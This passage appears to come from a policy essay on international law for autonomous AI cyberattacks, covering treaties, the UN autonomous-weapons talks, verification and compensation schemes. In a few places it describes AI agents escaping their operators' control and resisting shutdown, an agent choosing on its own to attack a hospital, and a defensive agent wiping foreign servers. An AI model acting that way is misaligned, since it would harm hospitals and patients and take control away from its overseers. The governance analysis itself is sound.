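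The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, comes closest to protecting weights. Members must let the owner of a commercially valuable secret stop others from dishonestly acquiring, disclosing or using it, provided that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. If State B is a member, its law should give the developer a claim against the gang. A developer that leaves its weights unguarded may lose its rights, but it breaches no duty to the hospital under TRIPS, because the agreement makes security only a condition of the developer's own rights.

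It is less clear whether a government breaches TRIPS when its spies steal secrets abroad. The government probably doesn't, because TRIPS is about the legal protection that members provide to owners. It could also try to rely on the agreement's security exception.

| | Covers acts no human intended? | Requires developers to guard weights? | Binds states in their own operations? | Compensates victims? |
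|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | No | No, but thieves can be prosecuted | No | No |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | No | No, but thieves can be prosecuted | No | Through national procedures |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Yes, if they affect human rights | Not specifically | Not in defence; optional for national security | Through remedies for human rights violations |
| TRIPS | No | Only to keep their own rights | Probably not | Only the owner of the secret |

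### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. UNIDIR's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Cyber Operations* recounts that when the parties set up a formal expert group in late 2016, they noted that the risks of cyber operations in relation to such weapons needed further thought. That wording could refer either to hackers who take over a drone or to software that does the damage itself.

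The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), the expert group's working draft, defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that joins weapons with other technology and can find, choose and attack a target while no human operator steps in. The agent in the example case does all of this. Under the draft, a system can meet the definition even if a person described the kind of target beforehand or the system only damages objects.

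The draft's word "weapons" may not cover the agent. State D could argue that the agent is itself a weapon, but the draft never mentions cyber operations or software that works alone. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the scenarios that UNIDIR prepared for delegates covered war in the air, on land and at sea. The draft therefore does not expressly exclude software-only operations, but the drafters do not seem to have had them in mind.

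Some of the draft's rules would suit AI agents well. Under these rules, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make by itself. They should be able to switch the system off in time, and the system should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human. If State B's army told an agent to attack any organisation in State D during a war, the army would be ignoring almost all of these rules. But the draft is part of a treaty on armed conflict, so it would not cover a criminal gang in peacetime, or an isolated attack by State B that did not amount to a conflict.

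The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. According to an automatic transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

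The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and that governments will decide only then whether to make it binding. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, but the convention works by consensus, so the United States and Russia could block the others.

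*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened during the last night of negotiations. A proposed "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a promise to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The Swiss government, which presided, called the result a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted it.

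Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. States did this in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel landmines in a separate treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on cyber operations might make attacks on hospitals more shameful, but several of the governments with the best hackers would probably not join.

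### The UN's new body on cyber security

The UN discusses cyber security in a different forum, with many of the same member states. Temporary working groups handled the subject for two decades. In 2025 the last group agreed to replace itself with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first full meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026.

The body starts with eleven voluntary norms, the agreed position that international law applies in cyberspace, and an old disagreement. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* explains that some governments want to implement the existing rules while others want new binding ones, and that a consensus rule in effect lets any state block a decision. Digital Watch reported that, during negotiations on the last working group's final report, many delegates were disappointed that references to the law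 of war had been removed while proposals for new conventions remained.

*Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, UNIDIR's summary of the July meeting, reports that states described AI as a way to find software flaws faster and to let less capable attackers do more. They also discussed ransomware against essential services, including the 2021 attack in which criminals disabled much of Ireland's health service. That attack resembles the one in the example case, except that people rather than an agent chose the target.

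Some delegations asked the body not to duplicate discussions of AI elsewhere in the UN. This is a sensible way to save time, but it could mean that no forum discusses autonomous cyber operations. The weapons experts spend their time on physical weapons, the cyber delegates may leave AI to others, and most general talks on AI avoid military matters. A thematic group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure could take up the subject, though it can only discuss the problem and recommend steps to the full membership. UNODA lists the group's first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026.

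The last working group's final report recognised the need to secure AI systems and their training data, according to IISD, a research institute that covers UN meetings. Because its norms are voluntary, the report does not oblige the United States to make developers guard their weights.

### Why governments disagree about new law

Russia wants a binding treaty on cyber security but opposes one on autonomous weapons. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that the Russian delegation stressed the need for legally binding agreements at the July meeting. In 2023, Russia and several allies had circulated an outline for a UN convention. At the September weapons meeting, Russia saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions on AI weapons and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

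These positions conflict less than they seem to. Russia's idea of "information security" includes control over what people read and post online, so the kind of treaty it wants could give governments new grounds for censorship. Such a treaty might also limit American hacking, while a treaty on autonomous weapons would limit weapons that Russia is building.

China has also favoured new legal instruments for cyberspace, and it proposed a voluntary code of conduct with Russia in 2011 and 2015. It has been more cautious on autonomous weapons, asking in September for a further mandate that every state could accept.

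The United States has generally resisted binding treaties on both subjects. It holds that existing law already applies to cyber operations and that voluntary norms can add detail. It also preferred voluntary norms at the weapons conference. It needs a treaty less than most governments do because it can regulate its own developers. For example, *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a US export-control directive that made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. A treaty might also restrict the AI agents that the government promised in March to adopt for disrupting hostile networks.

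European governments mostly agree with Washington on cyberspace, where the EU wants states to apply existing law. But many disagree with Washington on weapons, and Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven states that led the push for a binding protocol in November.

There is a reasonable legal argument against a new cyber treaty. If governments negotiate one, a state that has attacked a hospital could argue that no earlier rule forbade the attack. A treaty that needed Russian, Chinese and American approval might also be weaker than the existing rules on sovereignty and the use of force.

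A treaty could, however, add to the voluntary norms. Under one of the 2015 norms, states should not conduct activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" contrary to their legal obligations. If State B's officers told an agent to raise money and the agent chose to attack a hospital, they could claim they had not intentionally damaged anything. A treaty could remove that excuse by banning the reckless release of an agent that can attack a hospital.

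### Secrecy and verification

Even governments that wanted a ban would struggle to negotiate one, because they can't show one another their tools and so have no agreed account of what each side has. A state can display a missile without making it useless, but once it reveals a software flaw, everyone else can repair it. For example, the NSA could keep using EternalBlue only while Microsoft did not know about the flaw it exploited.

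Compliance would be even harder to check, because inspectors would have few visible objects to look for. New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 inspections a year, and their inspectors could count warheads on missiles. A model's weights fit on a few disks and can be copied in secret. The same model can also find flaws for a defender to repair or for an attacker to exploit. The Lieber Institute workshop noted that adding AI to cyber operations takes less effort than adding it to physical weapons, which need robotic parts for each environment.

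A ban on autonomy would also be hard to verify, because autonomy can be a setting. State B's army could require an agent to get human approval before each attack while inspectors watched, then remove that requirement when they left. The hospital could not tell from its damaged computers whether a human had approved the attack. State B's logs might show this, but State B could forge them.

Governments sometimes ban weapons without being able to check for them. Nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. Supporters of a cyber treaty can still argue that a ban means worse consequences for violators who are exposed, which is often how international law works. This argument supports rules about effects more than rules about methods, because outsiders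 can see that a cyberattack disabled a hospital but not whether a human directed it.

### A ban between the United States and China

Agreement among nearly 200 states looks unlikely, so the United States and China could start with a bilateral ban on autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure. They have the strongest AI developers, and a bilateral ban would not need Russia's consent.

The best argument for such a ban is self-interest. A government that fears its own cyber weapons could spread back to its own country has a reason to comply even if nobody can inspect its computers. Rosen and Kraprayoon's *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) warns that AI agents could escape their operators' control and prove impossible to shut down, and urges governments to build technical defences and establish clear lines of responsibility. It also cites NotPetya, a destructive program that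 governments have attributed to Russia. NotPetya spread from Ukraine in 2017, did billions of dollars of damage worldwide, and paralysed companies in Russia itself. An AI agent might also adapt to its victims' defences, which NotPetya could not do.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a small precedent by agreeing that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement with no means of verification, and it required little of either side because neither wanted to hand those decisions to a machine. Cyber operations are different because both governments carry them out constantly. American agencies have said that Chinese hackers placed themselves inside American infrastructure so that they could disrupt it in a future crisis. A ban on attacks would not obviously forbid such preparation, and a ban that covered it would also restrict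 American spying.

A treaty limited to "autonomous" operations would also leave a large gap. In the operation that Anthropic detected in 2025, people still chose the targets. A government could have one officer approve a list of hospitals and then say that its attack was not autonomous. It would be better to ban all cyberattacks on hospitals and add a separate duty to keep AI agents away from them.

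In the example case, the ban would help only if State B were China or the United States. Even then, the agreement would not cover State D unless the two countries had promised to spare everyone's infrastructure. If the gang acted for itself, the ban would not apply, though the two governments might also agree to arrest such gangs and disconnect their servers. A gang in a third country could ignore the arrangement. The agreement would be valuable in the most dangerous case, in which one great power releases an uncontrolled agent against another, but the hospital's loss is a much more ordinary case.

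### Red lines and political approval

Csernatoni and Pawlak want the EU to press for international limits on autonomous cyber weapons. They propose red lines around civilian critical infrastructure, hospitals and the systems that control nuclear weapons. High-risk deployments would need at least political approval and a written risk assessment, so that officers or suppliers could not decide alone.

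The requirement for approval is modest but useful. If State B's army had to ask a minister before it released the agent, State D could complain about a specific decision, and the minister would have a reason to ask what the agent might attack. A written assessment could also show whether anyone had foreseen the danger to hospitals. But State B would keep the assessment secret, and State D could see it only if a court ordered its release or somebody leaked it. A minister might also approve a whole campaign in one sentence, which would leave the agent as much freedom as before.

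Csernatoni and Pawlak model these limits on the frameworks for autonomous lethal weapons. They published their proposal in July, and in November the talks on those weapons failed to produce a mandate for binding rules. They argue that an EU push for such limits would work only with credible deterrence behind it. The EU depends heavily on American AI models and intelligence, and Washington increasingly treats AI as a tool for cyber operations. Deterrence also works poorly against a gang that nobody has identified.

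Another of their suggestions would do more against the gang. Attackers need computing power, hosting and ways to pay, and Csernatoni and Pawlak want rules on who can get high-risk access to such services, how suspicious use is detected and who may cut off an attacker. Under such rules, State C's server company might have had to check its new customer and report unusual activity before State D traced the attack. Other customers would lose some privacy. The gang could also move to a country that did not apply the rules, so many countries would need to join. The rules might still slow down criminals who had the weights but not enough computers of their own.

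Hospitals also need help that does not depend on a treaty. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that hospitals and town governments often have few technical staff and little spare equipment, and need more than a list of legal duties. Tested backups would probably have saved the hospital more money than an international limit on cyber operations.

### Rules for automatic defences

Agents that defend networks raise the opposite problem, because they may damage other people's computers while trying to protect the network they defend. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) use the example of an electricity substation that a defensive system may have to isolate within milliseconds, when human approval takes minutes or longer. They call this difference a "governance latency gap" and think that people must therefore set the system's limits in advance.

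They propose four principles: limits on what a defensive agent may do, thresholds at which a human must take over, records for later audits, and coordination between countries. In the earlier example, State D's agent wiped servers in State C that also held a clinic's records. A rule based on these principles might let the agent immediately block traffic at State D's own border but require a person to approve any action on a foreign computer. The clinic would keep its records, and the hospital would lose little protection. The rule would be harder to apply to electricity grids that cross borders, where isolating one substation can affect a neighbouring country at once.

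Yazdinejad and colleagues overstate the legal gap when they argue that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence depend on identifiable human intent, because on the usual view a state can violate another's sovereignty by accident. Their stronger point is that private companies will run most defensive agents, while the UN's norms are mainly about states. A treaty could address this by requiring each state to impose the same limits on its companies.

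### Compensation on the model of space law

All these proposals aim to prevent attacks, and none would compensate the hospital. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 offers a simple model for compensation. If a space object causes damage on the ground, the launching state must pay, even if it took every precaution. A launching state is any state that launched the object or paid for the launch, or whose territory or facility was used. If there are several, the victim's state can claim the full amount from any of them without first going through that state's courts.

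In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board fell on northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million. The two governments negotiated the settlement without going to court, and the Soviet Union did not admit liability.

A similar treaty on AI could make a state liable for harm done by any powerful model trained on its territory. In the example case, State D could then claim the hospital's $40 million from the United States without proving that the developer had been careless. If the treaty followed space law closely, the thieves' crimes would not defeat the claim. The 1972 convention has no general exception for damage caused by criminals, so a launching state would apparently have to pay if hackers seized its satellite and crashed it into a town. The United States could recover the money from the developer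 and would have a strong reason to set effective security standards.

The obvious objection is that the countries with the leading developers would have to agree to pay nearly everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such an arrangement for satellites in 1972, although they launched most of the world's satellites. But they could expect few accidents, and people could usually find out whose satellite had fallen. Criminals might use stolen models thousands of times a year, and the victims may never learn which model was used against them. If the criminals had trained American weights further in two other countries, lawyers could argue for years about which state had "launched" the model.

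The rule would also give governments a reason to restrict openly published models. China would be liable for attacks anywhere that used Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and might respond by forbidding companies to publish weights. Some people would welcome that, but lawful users and researchers would lose a great deal. Governments could limit the rule to models above a certain level of hacking ability, or to stolen weights, though a victim would then have to prove which kind of model the attacker had used.

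The space convention also has limits that would matter to the hospital. It covers injury and damage to property, so lost fees might not count. If the two states can't agree, they can set up a claims commission, but its decision is only a recommendation unless both have agreed to be bound by it.

### Making companies pay first

The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on loss from hazardous activities put the main burden on businesses. They recommend that each state make operators liable without proof of fault, require them to carry insurance or other financial security, and set up industry funds where appropriate. If the money runs out, the state should make sure more is available. Foreign victims should have the same access to the state's courts as local victims. The principles are not binding, but a state could adopt them without waiting for a treaty.

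In the example case, the principles would probably not cover the developer. They define the operator as the person in command or control of the activity when the incident occurs, which here is the gang. State D could argue that the relevant activity was storing a dangerous model and that the incident began with the theft. That reading is strained, and the principles, like the commission's earlier articles on prevention, concern activities with physical consequences. Governments that wanted to use them for AI would have to name the developer as the responsible party and state explicitly that theft does not excuse the developer.

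The treaties on oil spills from tankers suggest a better way to handle the theft. Under the 1992 rules, the ship's registered owner is liable up to a limit, even if not at fault, and must carry insurance. If someone else deliberately caused the whole spill, the owner does not have to pay, but an international fund can compensate the victims unless the cause was an act of war or something similar. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea finance the fund.

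A fund like this could pay the hospital without anyone first deciding whether two sets of criminals had broken the chain of causation, and without State D attributing the attack to State B. But if the fund excluded acts of war, it might refuse to pay when State B's army had run the agent, and the hospital would again depend on its government winning a claim.

Governments would also have to decide who contributes. Oil is easy to measure, and the oil fund charges companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes a year. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be the computing power that large developers and cloud companies use or sell. If every company paid the same rate, a careless developer would gain as much from the fund as a careful one, so companies that failed security audits would have to pay more. States with no large AI companies would have good reason to join, but the United States and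 China would probably join only if their companies preferred a predictable charge to lawsuits in dozens of countries.
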